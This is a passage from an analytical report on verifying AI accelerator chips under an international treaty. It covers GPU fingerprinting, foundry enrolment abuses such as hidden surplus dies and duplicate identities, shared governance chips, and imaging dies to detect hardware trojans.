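In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) measured how long each processing block takes to read from different memory addresses and recorded the delays in a table with a row for each block. They made 358 of these tables on an Nvidia RTX 5090 during six hours at full load. A typical block's delay varied by only 0.09 clock cycles, while an average read takes about 350.

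Alpay and Alpay then tested whether the maps could tell two chips apart, and the program assigned every block's profile to the right chip. However, the chips were an RTX 5090 with 170 processing blocks and an RTX PRO 6000 with 188, so counting the blocks would have been enough. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't establish that the maps can separate two chips of the same model, and rely on earlier GPU research for that claim. Their result shows that a map can stay stable for hours, but gives little reason to expect that it could distinguish two H100s.

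The maps are more useful for checking the declared model. On a B200, which has two compute dies, the blocks divide into two groups of 74, and a read that crosses between the dies takes about 30 extra cycles. An older V100 shows no such division. The H200 also has two groups, with a 31-cycle delay between them, because its cache has two halves. A two-die replica of the H200 could perhaps show a similar delay if the gap between its dies fell where the original's cache divides.

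### False accepts and false rejects

An inspector has to set a limit on how far a fingerprint may differ from the registered one. A looser limit reduces the false reject rate, the share of right chips that fail, but increases the false accept rate, the share of wrong chips that pass.

At a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000, a state with a million spare chips would have about 100 that pass as any given declared unit. If the fingerprint never changes, the state can take as long as it needs to find them by measuring the declared unit and then its spares.

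The state gains nothing by replacing one good H100 with another, but it could benefit from substituting a lookalike that is partly defective or contains an altered circuit. It could also use one accelerator in place of another by presenting it at two sites under different names, since each declared unit in a register of 100,000 chips would have about ten lookalikes.

The inspector can reduce the problem by requiring a unit to pass several challenges. If the results are independent, the chances multiply.

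| Challenges passed | Chance that a wrong chip passes them all | Expected lookalikes per declared unit among a million spares | Expected matching pairs across 100,000 declared units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10 million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in a trillion | 0.000001 | 0.1 |

Two challenges would protect almost any single unit, but a state that can choose among 100,000 units would still expect to find about 1,000 matching pairs. Three challenges would probably leave no matching pairs and would take about nine seconds with Tee and Happel's method.

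Extra challenges also give genuine chips more chances to fail. If each challenge wrongly rejects 1 per cent of them, three would reject about 3,000 of 100,000 genuine chips. Allowing a second attempt at each challenge would reduce this to about 30, if the noise differs between attempts. It would also roughly double the false accept rate of each challenge, which would raise the expected number of matching pairs from 0.1 to 0.8. A fourth challenge would bring that number back below 0.1.

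### Why inspectors must measure independence

Two chips that respond alike to one seed may respond alike to others, especially if systematic variation affected both in the same way. Suppose a lookalike that has passed one challenge has a 1 in 10 chance of passing each further one. Three challenges would then leave one lookalike per declared unit instead of one in a million. The state could also find that lookalike in advance by testing its spares with its own seeds.

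To measure independence, researchers would have to find pairs of chips that match on one seed and count how often they match on another. Tee and Happel's 24 GPUs form only 276 pairs. Even if none of those pairs had matched, the false accept rate could be as high as about 1 in 100. Ten thousand GPUs would form about 50 million pairs. If the false accept rate were 1 in 10,000, about 5,000 pairs would match on any given seed, enough for a good estimate of how often they match on another seed.

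Tee and Happel also ran 16 seeds on eight GPUs and found that the seeds produced clearly different fingerprints. This is encouraging evidence against replay, but it doesn't establish independence, because two similar chips could change in the same way from seed to seed.

A challenge that uses another part of the accelerator is more likely to be independent. *Memory-Centric Computing* (2026) describes fingerprints made by reading memory faster than its specification allows and recording the errors. In tests on 223 chips of LPDDR4, a type of memory common in phones, this took 88.2 milliseconds at any operating temperature. An accelerator's memory and compute dies usually come from different factories, so two units with similar compute dies would rarely have similar memory too. Researchers would have to repeat the work on high-bandwidth memory, and inspectors would need to control its timing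 settings, which an accelerator may not allow.

### Ageing, temperature, updates and repairs

A treaty fingerprint has to last for years, and none of these GPU experiments ran that long on a fixed set of chips. Laor and colleagues followed 21 PCs for 24 days and saw a slight decline in accuracy with one browser and no decline with another. Li and colleagues expect wear to slow GPU cores over time. If the cores slow by different amounts, the order in which threads finish a race could change.

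Restarting a machine may change its fingerprint. Laor and colleagues trained their classifier on ten PCs, but it was only 50.3 per cent accurate when they tested it after a reboot. Some machines kept their fingerprints, while others had a different one after every restart. Tee and Happel list power cycling, transport and temperature among the conditions that still need testing.

Laor and colleagues found no effect from temperature between 26.4 and 37 °C, but the RTX 5090 in Alpay and Alpay's test ran at about 62 °C. An inspector could warm every unit to the same temperature before measuring it, or record each chip at several temperatures during enrolment.

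A software update can disturb the fingerprints of many chips at once. In the browser experiments, a classifier trained on one major version of Chrome was about 90 per cent accurate on that version and 60 per cent accurate on the next. A firmware update that changes how an accelerator assigns work to its processing blocks could have a similar effect. If the accelerator allows it, inspectors could load an agreed test version of the firmware at every visit. Otherwise they would have to confirm each unit's identity before the update, watch the installation and record its new fingerprint immediately afterwards.

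Inspectors could account for gradual ageing by replacing the fingerprint in the register with the new one after every successful check. But a cheater could then swap in a series of lookalikes, each slightly less like the original chip. Keeping the first fingerprint and limiting the total drift allowed from it would prevent this, though inspectors would first need to know how much genuine chips drift.

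Repairs are simpler if the package survives, because the processor-swap experiment suggests that a fingerprint should stay with the chip when a technician replaces the board. If the package has failed, the replacement chip needs a new enrolment, and the inspector should take the old chip. Otherwise, a state could report working accelerators as broken and keep them.

### Replay and simulation

Replaying recorded responses is difficult as long as the seeds stay secret. An H200 would need almost 400 years to run Tee and Happel's test on every possible 32-bit seed. However, the register would contain responses to only a few hundred seeds per chip. Anyone who controls the host computer during registration could save those seeds and responses, so the registrar must use a host that the inspected state cannot observe.

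A state could also build a model that predicts the chip's responses. Because the state owns the accelerator, it can run the race whenever it likes and collect nearly 11 million examples a year from a single chip. The model doesn't have to be perfect, because a prediction passes if it falls within the allowed distance.

Nobody has shown how hard this would be. Tee and Happel developed their race by trial and error because the H200's internal details are proprietary, and Laor and colleagues could not determine which physical effect caused the differences they measured. Li and Merchant call for tests of software fingerprints against modelling attacks. Some of the signal might come from which spare processing blocks the manufacturer has switched off, a pattern that a state making its own accelerators could copy from one chip to another.

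A time limit helps only if the simulation is slow. Tee and Happel's race also has the same weakness as SAGE's checksum. A cheater who speeds up the genuine chip can use the time saved to answer from farther away. Finishing a 2.9-second run 1 per cent early would allow an answer from 2,900 kilometres away. Isolating the server prevents remote answers, but a good enough simulation could still run on hardware inside the server.

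SEMI's *Stopping Counterfeits with Physics* (2026) reports a proposal from Bertrand Cambou of the company High Entropy Security to test whether a chip is "alive". Repeated readings of a genuine device contain natural noise and drift, and an AI model would flag readings that lack them. This should catch a crude recording, but a state with millions of genuine readings could learn to imitate the noise.

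Tee and Happel suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that a cheater who has defeated the known ones must worry about others. Inspectors would have to run these programs at registration, out of the state's sight, to record responses for later comparison.

### Software or external probes

The GPU tests above need only software. If the operator runs them on its own machines, an inspector could check 100,000 accelerators in a day without travelling. But Li and Merchant warn that someone who controls the operating system, driver or firmware may be able to replay responses, alter voltage and timing settings, or change the enrolment data. The timed checksum that Ivanov and colleagues built could help show that the fingerprinting program is running unaltered. Even with a trusted host, the inspector would depend on the accelerator's firmware.

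An inspector could instead attach probes to the board and record the unit's current or radio emissions during a fixed workload. The state would then have to fake a physical signal, which is harder than changing numbers in a reply. The inspector could also use the same equipment to look for altered circuits.

Probes are slow, though. At ten minutes per unit, testing 100,000 accelerators would take almost 17,000 hours. The board's power components would also affect the reading, so a legitimate repair could make a genuine accelerator fail the test. Since none of these GPU studies used external probes, inspectors would first need measurements from many accelerators of the same model. For now, it makes sense to run software tests on every unit and try probes on a small sample.

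### What a match proves

A convincing match means only that the chip under test is the chip that someone enrolled. An Ascend 950 whose meter was already undercounting at enrollment has its own process variation, like any other chip, so it would pass even if an inspector tested it every week with a new seed.

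## Trusting the foundry that registers the chips

Every test of identity compares a chip with the first record made of it, either a key or a fingerprint. For an H100 in a Chinese data centre, TSMC and Nvidia created the first records without China's involvement. For an Ascend 950, SMIC makes the die and, unless the agreement provides otherwise, Huawei supplies the list of identities. China would then be vouching for its own chips, and a later match would show only that it had kept its records consistent.

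Baker and colleagues count untrusted designers and manufacturers among the main obstacles to relying on a chip's security features, especially between the United States and China. A firmware update can fix some flaws introduced during design or manufacturing, but a flaw in the silicon could mean replacing millions of accelerators.

### Four ways to abuse enrolment

The simplest abuse is to leave chips off the register. A foundry could make 50,000 good dies, report 45,000 and divert the rest before anyone records them. Tests of declared units can't reveal this, because nobody presents the surplus chips to an inspector. Inspectors would learn of them only if the factory's accounts failed to balance or someone found where the chips were running. But if the state replaced a declared chip with a surplus one, a fingerprint test could detect the swap.

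The state could instead alter the circuit and then register every chip. The keys and fingerprints would match the registry, so inspectors would have to find the change with functional tests, images of the silicon, or measurements of the chip's power use and timing.

Whoever loads the keys could also give two chips the same identifying number and private key, and register only one. The unregistered chip could then share the other's licence and answer its location challenges. Because both chips sign with the same key, inspectors can't tell them apart by their signatures. They could use a fingerprint instead, provided that they recorded it themselves and that their challenge reaches the unregistered chip.

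Finally, the state could use measurements taken at enrolment to simulate the chip's fingerprint. Before packaging, a foundry can press fine probes onto test pads on the die and measure circuits that the package will later cover. If the state kept these measurements and every response recorded at enrolment, it would have better data for a simulator than it could collect later through software. Running a demanding workload in an isolated server would expose a weak simulator, but might not expose one running on a working, altered accelerator.

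### Who has to cooperate

*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), from the US standards institute NIST, examines how much worse a threat becomes when insiders at different stages work together. It divides a chip's life into eight stages, from concept to end of life. For hardware trojans, the insiders who matter are the designer, the integrator who combines blocks from different suppliers, and the manufacturer. If all three collude, the threat scores 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. Without the manufacturer it scores 8, and without the designer it scores 6.

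The designer is the greater threat because someone who knows the circuit can choose a trigger that almost never occurs, whereas a manufacturer has to add parts to a finished layout. The scale only ranks the threats, so a score of 8 doesn't mean twice the danger of a 4. But the ranking suggests a treaty body should put at least as much effort into reviewing designs as into watching the foundry.

Nobody can insert a trojan during testing, but Rekhi and colleagues call that stage critical because a corrupt tester could let altered chips through. In a separate example about stolen designs, they also call provisioning critical, when someone loads keys and other sensitive data into the chip. Their examples do not cover surplus production or duplicate identities, but the question of who must cooperate applies to all four abuses.

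| Abuse | Who must cooperate | What could catch it later |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus chips | Foundry, wafer testers, packaging plant and a source of memory | Factory accounts, or discovery of the hidden site |
| Altered chips registered as clean | Designer or foundry, and testers if the change affects their results | Functional tests if there is no trigger, otherwise imaging or power and timing measurements |
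| Two chips with one identity | Whoever loads the keys, and a source of surplus chips | Fingerprints that inspectors recorded |
| Measurements kept for a simulator | Wafer testers or whoever runs enrolment | Isolation with a demanding workload, in some cases |

An agreement is safer when cheating requires cooperation between separate companies in different countries. Making a secret surplus of H100s would require help from TSMC in Taiwan and memory, most of which comes from South Korea. But the Ascend's designer, its current foundry and a growing share of its other suppliers are Chinese, so one government could order them all to take part. An inspector should therefore assume the worst score on the scale and try to place people whom the state doesn't control at enough stages that every combination capable of cheating would need at least one of them.

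### Enrolling at wafer test or after packaging

A foundry first learns which dies work at wafer test. Inspectors who enrol chips at this stage can count the good dies before anyone can divert them. But a bare die has no memory attached and can't run at full power for long, so many of the tests for accelerators would not work yet. Its fingerprint might also change once packaging changes its cooling and wiring, and the packaging plant could still mount a different die in place of the enrolled one.

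After packaging, inspectors can run a full workload and record a fingerprint under normal conditions, but by then some good dies may have disappeared. It is safer for inspectors to also list each working die's number earlier, at wafer test, and then require every listed number to reappear in a finished accelerator or among the packaging plant's rejects.

The second visit is also the best time to create keys. Flashbots estimates that up to ten parties may handle a chip during packaging, testing and other steps before delivery. If the chip generates its own key, inspectors can start that process once they have the finished unit, so nobody who handled it earlier could have copied the key.

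Fingerprinting chips at this scale would require a large but manageable test hall. Tee and Happel's method would take 3.4 hours per chip to record five years of challenges, so enrolling 1.5 million accelerators a year would occupy almost 600 test positions day and night.

### How a small lie about yield hides thousands of chips

Suppose a foundry prints 140 dies on each wafer and 35 per cent of them work. Each die is 400 square millimetres, like those of the Ascend 950. A thousand wafers would produce 49,000 good dies. If the foundry reported a yield of 32 per cent, it would declare 44,800 and keep the other 4,200. The lower figure would not look suspicious, because yields vary from one batch to the next and usually improve as a process matures.

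Across 60,000 wafers, enough for about 1.5 million two-die accelerators, the same three points would hide 252,000 dies, or 126,000 accelerators. If each ran at half the speed of an H100, together they would match 63,000 H100s.

Much smaller lies would also matter. MIRI's draft treaty limits undeclared clusters to the equivalent of 16 H100s, which is 32 accelerators, or 64 dies, if each accelerator is half as fast as an H100. Misreporting 64 of the 8.4 million dies on those 60,000 wafers would change the reported yield by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Auditing yield percentages could reveal a large fraud but not one this small.

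Inspectors would do better to account for every die. Each wafer has a known number of positions, and the foundry would have to present either a registered chip or a dead die for each one. In the example, the foundry would have about 5.5 million dead dies a year, weighing at most four tonnes in total, so they would be easy to store. Inspectors could retest a random sample to check for good dies among the scrap. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) similarly calls for failed devices to go to a trusted facility for destruction.

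A foundry could defeat this count by secretly processing extra wafers. One undeclared wafer would supply 49 good dies and 91 dead ones, and each dead die could replace a good one stolen from a declared wafer, leaving the state with 140 good dies. Inspectors therefore need to count wafers as well.

Inspectors can check the wafer count against mask use. Every wafer passes under the mask for each layer, so a log of exposures gives an independent estimate of production. The log also helps detect altered designs. NDIA's *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), written by a US defence-industry working group, points out that foundries periodically replace worn masks and that an attacker could use a replacement to introduce a changed layout. Inspectors would therefore need to compare every new mask with the approved layout, even years into production.

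### Watching the factory and its gates

Baker adapts methods from nuclear arms control to detect secret production. To catch a factory that under-reports its output, inspectors would put instruments on the chip-making machines or their power supplies, track purchases of wafers and other materials, and monitor everything leaving the site. To find undeclared machines, they would inspect the building and check its layout for hidden rooms. To find an entirely secret factory, they would use satellite images, equipment suppliers' sales records and short-notice visits to suspicious sites.

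Monitoring factory gates worked well for missiles, but dies are far easier to smuggle. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, American inspectors stationed at a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, checked vehicles large enough to hold a banned missile. The 4,200 hidden dies from a thousand wafers would weigh about 3 kilograms and fit in a briefcase. A foundry that also makes phone processors would ship boxes of legitimate dies every day, and inspectors would have to open some of them.

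Inspectors have another chance to catch the diversion at the packaging plant, because dies are of little use until the plant combines them with memory. The 126,000 hidden accelerators in the example would use more than half of the high-bandwidth memory that Epoch AI expects Chinese producers to supply for the Ascend 950 in 2026. If inspectors keep separate accounts of compute dies, memory stacks and interposers, a state has to falsify all three consistently. The state could avoid part of this check by using the cheaper memory in one version of the 950.

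*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes that factory inspections also enforce a maximum output and ensure that a foundry makes only authorised designs. It also proposes verifying that new chips contain the agreed governance functions.

There are few enough factories to make such inspections realistic. Baker notes that TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC each report fewer than 20 modern plants, and calculates that inspecting AI chips need not cost much more, as a share of the world economy, than nuclear inspections do. But the estimate assumes that inspectors can verify a factory's output without interrupting production, and the cost could be much higher if they can't.

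### Pulling samples at the factory gate

Aarne and Petrie suggest extensively testing about one in a thousand finished devices. Laboratories would feed these samples unusual inputs, check that their tamper protection works and image some of them to compare with the agreed design. If 1,000 devices had been altered, there would be a 63 per cent chance of sampling at least one, but the laboratory would still have to recognise the alteration.

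Inspectors have to choose the samples themselves after the foundry has finished the chips, because otherwise the foundry could set aside a clean batch for them. Aarne and Petrie add several precautions, including assigning chips to test facilities at random, having someone other than the manufacturer test them, and putting cameras and representatives from each bloc inside the factory. Machines could also require approval from an international body before printing a different design.

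Another proposed safeguard is to give customers random selections of devices, so that nobody can arrange to buy a compromised batch. This works against a criminal group or a dishonest supplier, but it would do much less against a state with authority over every buyer, which could collect the altered chips after delivery.

Aarne and Petrie expect these layers to make production harder to attack than the finished devices. That seems plausible for the case they mainly consider, a small security chip made in a dedicated factory. But SMIC's advanced lines also make phone processors, so locking its machines to a single design would be impractical. The inspectors would also depend on the state for visas, electricity and access to the building, and the state could tamper with their equipment while they slept.

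### Splitting production between foundries

Split manufacturing is meant to prevent an untrusted foundry from seeing the whole circuit. One foundry makes the transistors and another adds the upper layers of wiring. NDIA concluded in 2017 that split manufacturing would not be practical in the near future, because the second foundry has to align its masks precisely with the first foundry's work and use compatible materials. Each pairing of foundries effectively creates a new manufacturing process, and both companies have to share some of their most sensitive information.

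Even if these problems were solved, the method would do little to stop a state from altering its own accelerators. Huawei already knows the whole circuit, so hiding half of it from SMIC would achieve nothing. A foreign second foundry could count wafers independently, but inspectors can do that far more cheaply.

NDIA was more optimistic about dividing a design into two complete chips, made in different factories and connected in one package. For a treaty, the state's own foundry could make the accelerator, and a foundry elsewhere could make a small separate chip to handle the governance functions. The parties would then have to trust much less of the accelerator chip, as long as all traffic to and from it passed through the small chip.

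### A governance chip that both sides have reviewed

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, develop this idea under the name flexHEG. They would seal each accelerator, or a group of them, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that handles all communication with the outside. If the enclosure detected tampering, it would erase the keys and could permanently disable the accelerator. Anyone could examine the design, and all parties would monitor its supply chain.

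Aarne and Petrie describe several ways to agree on such a design. The quickest is to review an existing one, but commercial security chips usually face weaker attackers and tight release schedules. Open designs would be a better starting point. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) mentions OpenTitan, a Google project, and Caliptra, a security block that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Microsoft have agreed to adopt. An outsider can check these designs for backdoors without trusting the designer.

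Reviewers can still miss a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle flaws in two American encryption standards. A joint team that had to justify every choice from the beginning would make such flaws harder to plant, but would take longer.

If the two sides can't work together, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever the processors' outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would then be useless without a matching fault in the other. Aarne and Petrie think the added cost might rise from, say, 5 per cent of the accelerator's price to 10 per cent. Both sides would still have to trust the part that compares the outputs and the enclosure around it, so one side's enclosure might have to go inside the other's.

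A shared governance chip would make altered accelerators and duplicate identities much harder to use, because the identity and the meter would no longer be on a die that the state made by itself. It would not prevent overproduction, and the state could run surplus accelerators without the enclosure, so inspectors would still have to account for every die.

### Neutral verifiers and levels of assurance

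In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026), Ilhan, Withers and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative set out a threat model covering every stage from design through manufacturing and assess the available defences. They conclude that no single technique provides enough protection and recommend combining several. They also recommend matching the level of assurance to how critical the chip is, and focusing most effort on the products and production steps where a successful attack would do the most harm.

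NDIA proposed three levels of trust for US military chips, based on how much damage a compromised chip could do and how hostile its surroundings would be. A treaty could use similar levels. The governance chip might get the strictest checks, including a full design review and imaging of samples. Accelerators might get complete die accounting and fingerprints, and phone processors might get only a rough count.

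The lowest level can't be too lax. If nobody opened the boxes of phone processors, a foundry could ship accelerator dies in them. Anyone who opened a box would easily spot the accelerator dies, because the Ascend 950's dies are about three times as large as Huawei's phone chips.

Ilhan and colleagues would give the verification to neutral third parties. Choosing them could be difficult, because few people understand advanced chip production and most who do work for companies or countries with an interest in the result. Flashbots suggests assigning chips to verifiers at random and having a second verifier recheck some of them. The organisers could also secretly include chips that should fail, to check that the verifiers are doing the work. These precautions help against lazy or bribed verifiers, but they would not help if the foundry picked the whole group, and Flashbots accepts that this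 would limit how far anyone could trust the group.

### Trade secrets

A foundry would have serious objections. Instruments on its machines could reveal its process steps, and images of its chips could help competitors. According to Flashbots, foundries protect their layout files and the design kits for their advanced processes with confidentiality agreements, and might refuse to work with chip designers who helped publish such images. Foundries also hold other customers' secrets. SMIC would also worry that American inspectors might learn which foreign machines and spare parts it depends on and use this to tighten export controls.

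To detect overproduction, inspectors need to know how many wafers entered the line and what happened to each die, but not the temperatures or chemicals used. A foundry could keep its detailed records and send inspectors only a hash of them each day. Inspectors would later choose a few batches at random, and the foundry would show them the records for only those batches. They could then use the hash to check whether anyone had changed the records since it was sent. Ilhan and colleagues likewise see privacy-preserving data sharing as a way around the industry's secrecy.

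The industry has commercial reasons to build part of this system. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* reports a proposal for signed records that track each chip from raw wafer to finished device, with independent reviewers to check them. But a foundry can sign a false yield figure, so inspectors would still have to count the dies.

Design review is harder to reconcile with secrecy, which is another reason to put the governance functions on a separate open chip. The foundry could also allow closer inspection of a small chip that didn't need its most advanced process.

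### Chips already in use

None of these measures can be applied to chips that have already been made. When an agreement takes effect, there will be millions of accelerators whose production nobody monitored, and inspectors can only enrol them in the condition they find them. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chipmakers' records and any existing government registers. They expect it to cover most chips, because a fairly small number of large companies own them and export rules already require many records. But they acknowledge that a government could press its companies to falsify records, and that nobody could prove that no secret data centres exist.

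The risk of altered silicon depends on where the chips came from. Rekhi and colleagues hold that trojans can be added to a chip only before it is packaged. China would therefore have had little chance to alter the circuits of the genuine H100s in its data centres, although it could have changed their boards or firmware. Inspectors could check the numbers burned into these dies against TSMC's production records, which would expose invented and duplicate numbers. For older Ascends, China itself would supply the equivalent records, except for any dies that TSMC had made.

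Older accelerators also give a state less reason to tamper, since a chip like the H100 has no sealed usage log to falsify. The greater danger is that the state never presents some of its chips. China might be especially reluctant to declare smuggled accelerators, since each one would be evidence against the people who supplied it. An amnesty for chips declared before a deadline could make the first count more complete.

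Enrolment is useful even when a chip's history is uncertain. Inspectors can test the chip's performance, record a fingerprint and install approved firmware, which makes a later swap much harder. They can't rule out earlier changes, so the agreement could treat these chips as unmetered and rely more on monitoring the buildings that house them.

Scher and Thiergart list tracking existing chips among the measures that need to begin early. They estimate that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing hardware would take one to three years, and that designing more secure chips and waiting for them to make up most of the world's stock would take two to five. Every accelerator that a foundry ships in the meantime is one more that inspectors will have to enrol in whatever condition they find it.

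## Imaging a chip and comparing it with its design

Imaging a chip's circuit doesn't depend on any signal from the chip, so it can reveal a trojan that no test would trigger. It also works on accelerators whose production nobody monitored. But an H100 has 80 billion transistors, and the methods that can show individual transistors across a whole die destroy the chip.

### Taking the chip apart

The laboratory first has to reach the die. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers on recovering circuits from chips, reports that laboratories usually dissolve plastic packages in acid and can mill off a metal lid that covers several dies.

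Many laboratories then cut straight through all the layers of one sample, destroying it, to find the material and thickness of each layer. According to *CRESS* (2026), a laboratory with a database of manufacturing processes can use such measurements to identify the process that made the chip. This may be all an inspector needs for a suspected replica. The standard cells of SMIC's N+3 process differ in height from those of TSMC's comparable process, so a few measurements could show that a supposed H100 came from the wrong foundry.

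Finding an altered circuit takes much more work. One approach is to strip the wiring from the front, one layer at a time, with chemicals, polishing or an ion beam, and to photograph each layer before removing it. The surface has to stay flat across the whole die, and stopping a moment too late can erase part of the next layer. The other approach is to remove the silicon from the back until the transistors appear. This requires just one round of preparation but shows only the bottom of the chip, where the standard cells are.

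A scanning electron microscope then sweeps a beam of electrons across the surface and records the electrons that come back. Each picture covers a tiny part of the die, so the laboratory takes thousands of overlapping pictures, which software stitches into a mosaic.

Finally, the software lines up the mosaic with the layout file, which lists the position, size and type of every cell. It cuts out the picture of each cell and checks whether the cell looks like the listed type.

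### A search for 40 planted changes

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) reports the best public test of this method. The researchers used four chips that one of them had designed, made on 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes, each with an imaged area of one or two square millimetres. They milled and etched the chips from the back and photographed the lowest layer.

The researchers could not add trojans to finished chips, so one group altered the layout files instead. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the other group then had to find the mismatches without knowing what or where they were. Each layout had ten changes at random positions. Four imitated adding a logic cell where the design had only filler, and six imitated replacing a cell with another of the same size.

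The software looked for added cells by checking for vias, the vertical connections between layers, in places that should contain only filler. It looked for exchanged cells by comparing each cell with a template, a picture of another cell listed as the same type.

Puschner and colleagues found 37 of the 40 changes, including all 16 additions. The three they missed were all exchanged cells on the 28 nm chip. Their software also raised about 500 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, and they traced the alarms for 161 cells to dust or debris. Ruhr University Bochum expects a clean room and a microscope designed for chips to improve the results.

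The perfect score on additions is encouraging, because a cheater whose chip must pass functional tests is more likely to use a hidden trigger, which needs extra cells. However, a cheater could choose positions and cell types more cleverly than a random process would.

### Cells that look the same

The misses at 28 nm might have come from noisy images or from cells that look alike. To find out which, Dorschel and colleagues used the same images to reduce each cell type to the positions of its vias. They combined up to 50 copies of each type and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed most of the noise from individual images.

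They then compared every pair of cell types with the same width but different functions. The similarity score is the share of vias that line up when the software lays one cell over the other. If two cells have 16 vias between them and 12 line up, the score is 12/16, or 0.75. A score of 1 means the via patterns are identical.

The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 on the three older processes and 0.50 at 28 nm. Five pairs of cells at 28 nm had identical via patterns, although one cell in each pair gives the opposite output to the other. A sharper microscope would not help distinguish these cells by their vias.

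Dorschel and colleagues also repeated the original search with their score and found all 24 exchanged cells, because none of the random exchanges used an identical pair. A cheater who knew the cell library would pick an identical pair, as the researchers did in their simulated attack on a RISC-V processor.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area imaged | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
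| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Added cells found (Puschner and colleagues) | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Exchanged cells found (Puschner and colleagues) | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms in that search for exchanged cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Exchanged cells found (Dorschel and colleagues) | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| False alarms in that search | 30 | Over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |
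| Average similarity of cell pairs | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Pairs with identical vias | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The 65 nm false alarms came from bright spots in the images that the software mistook for vias. Template matching handled those images better, so Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods.

If the problem is that some cells in the library look identical, the designer can avoid using them. Dorschel and colleagues told their design software to avoid all nine cell types in the five identical pairs and laid out the 28 nm processor again. Area, timing and power each worsened by less than 0.05 per cent. Someone at the foundry could still insert a banned cell, but the design would no longer contain an identical-looking cell that it could be mistaken for.

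A treaty could easily adopt this rule. Inspectors could run the similarity test once for each cell library and then check that the layout contains none of the banned types. The researchers expect cells to look even more alike on smaller processes, although their evidence for this trend comes from a single 28 nm library.

Other changes to the layout are less reliable. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 chip designers in four teams tried to protect layouts for a 7 nm process against trojans. Even the highly optimised layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses, so a well-protected layout doesn't remove the need to image the finished chip.

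### What a picture of the cells leaves out

Both studies assume that the layout is trustworthy, and Dorschel and colleagues consider only an attacker who swaps one cell from the foundry's library for another. Neither assumption is safe when a state designs and makes its own accelerator.

A state that controls the library could draw a new cell that has the same vias as a permitted cell but a different function. It could also change only the dopants. Dorschel and colleagues expect good dopant images of an entire die to be expensive and difficult to obtain.

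More basically, this comparison checks the cells but not the wires above them. A state that makes its own accelerators could leave every cell in place and connect the meter differently using only a few new wiring masks. To detect this change, the laboratory has to strip the die from the front and follow the wires through every layer that carries them.

### From a square millimetre to an accelerator

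The H100's die is 846 times as large as the area imaged on the 28 nm chip. At 36 hours for each area of that size, one microscope would need about three and a half years to image the H100's bottom layer alone.

The H100's cells are also smaller. A typical 28 nm cell is about 800 nanometres tall, while cells on TSMC's N6 process are 240 nanometres tall. To show them in the same detail, the microscope would need to record about 11 times as many pixels, which brings the total to nearly 40 years. The H100 uses a newer process than N6, so this estimate is probably too low.

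Faster microscopes could make imaging a chip practical for a government. At 5 nanometres per pixel and 10 million pixels a second, one microscope would image the bottom layer of an H100 in 38 days and produce about 33 terabytes of data. The wiring layers would take up to another 17 months, as they would for someone copying the chip, but a laboratory with several samples could shorten this by using several microscopes at once.

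The computing is manageable too. If an average cell has ten transistors, an H100 has about 8 billion cells. Dorschel and colleagues needed 20 hours on a laptop to find the vias in the 1.5 million cells of the 28 nm chip. At that rate, finding the vias in an H100's cells would take about 109,000 laptop-hours, or less than five days on 1,000 laptops.

False alarms would need more attention. At the 28 nm rate of 91 false alarms per 1.5 million cells, an H100 would produce about 500,000. Reviewing each for ten seconds would take about 1,400 hours of work, which a team of ten could finish in a month. The rate would probably be higher for a smaller process. Inspectors would also have to decide how many unexplained cells to tolerate, since a working trojan may need only two or three.

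It is less certain that the preparation works on such a large die. A slight tilt that doesn't matter over one millimetre could leave silicon on one side of a three-centimetre die and remove the transistors on the other. Karadağ and colleagues note that perfect results require several samples of the same chip, because mistakes in preparation can't be undone. They also say the preparation and imaging equipment costs millions of dollars.

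Published research on chip imaging is well behind current production. Karadağ and colleagues found only four papers on imaging chips with fin-shaped transistors, the type used in the A100 and H100, which manufacturers introduced at 22 nm around 2012. They found none on the next type of transistor, introduced around 2022, and warn that nobody can properly verify chips from current processes. The published work may understate what laboratories can do, since commercial firms photograph individual transistors in phone processors from SMIC's most advanced process and government laboratories rarely publish their methods. But a treaty body would need a method with known error rates, and no public study reports error rates for a chip as advanced as an accelerator.

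Newer accelerators will be harder to image. Nvidia's Blackwell has two large compute dies, which doubles the work. Each memory stack also has a base die that contains logic and sits under several layers of memory. If Huawei stacks its compute dies as planned, a laboratory will have to finish imaging one die before grinding it away to reach the next. Intel's 18A process puts power wiring on the back of the die, so a laboratory would have to remove that wiring before it could see the cells from behind.

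Inspectors could avoid most of these difficulties by imaging only the most important part, a separate governance chip. A 5-square-millimetre chip made at 28 nm would take about eight days to image at the speed of the 2023 study. Its designers could choose a library without lookalike cells, and its wiring would be coarse enough to image with published methods. This strengthens the case for a separate chip, provided that no links bypass it.

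### Infrared light through the back of the chip

All of these methods destroy the chip they examine. With a non-destructive method, an inspector could examine an accelerator and then return it to the rack.

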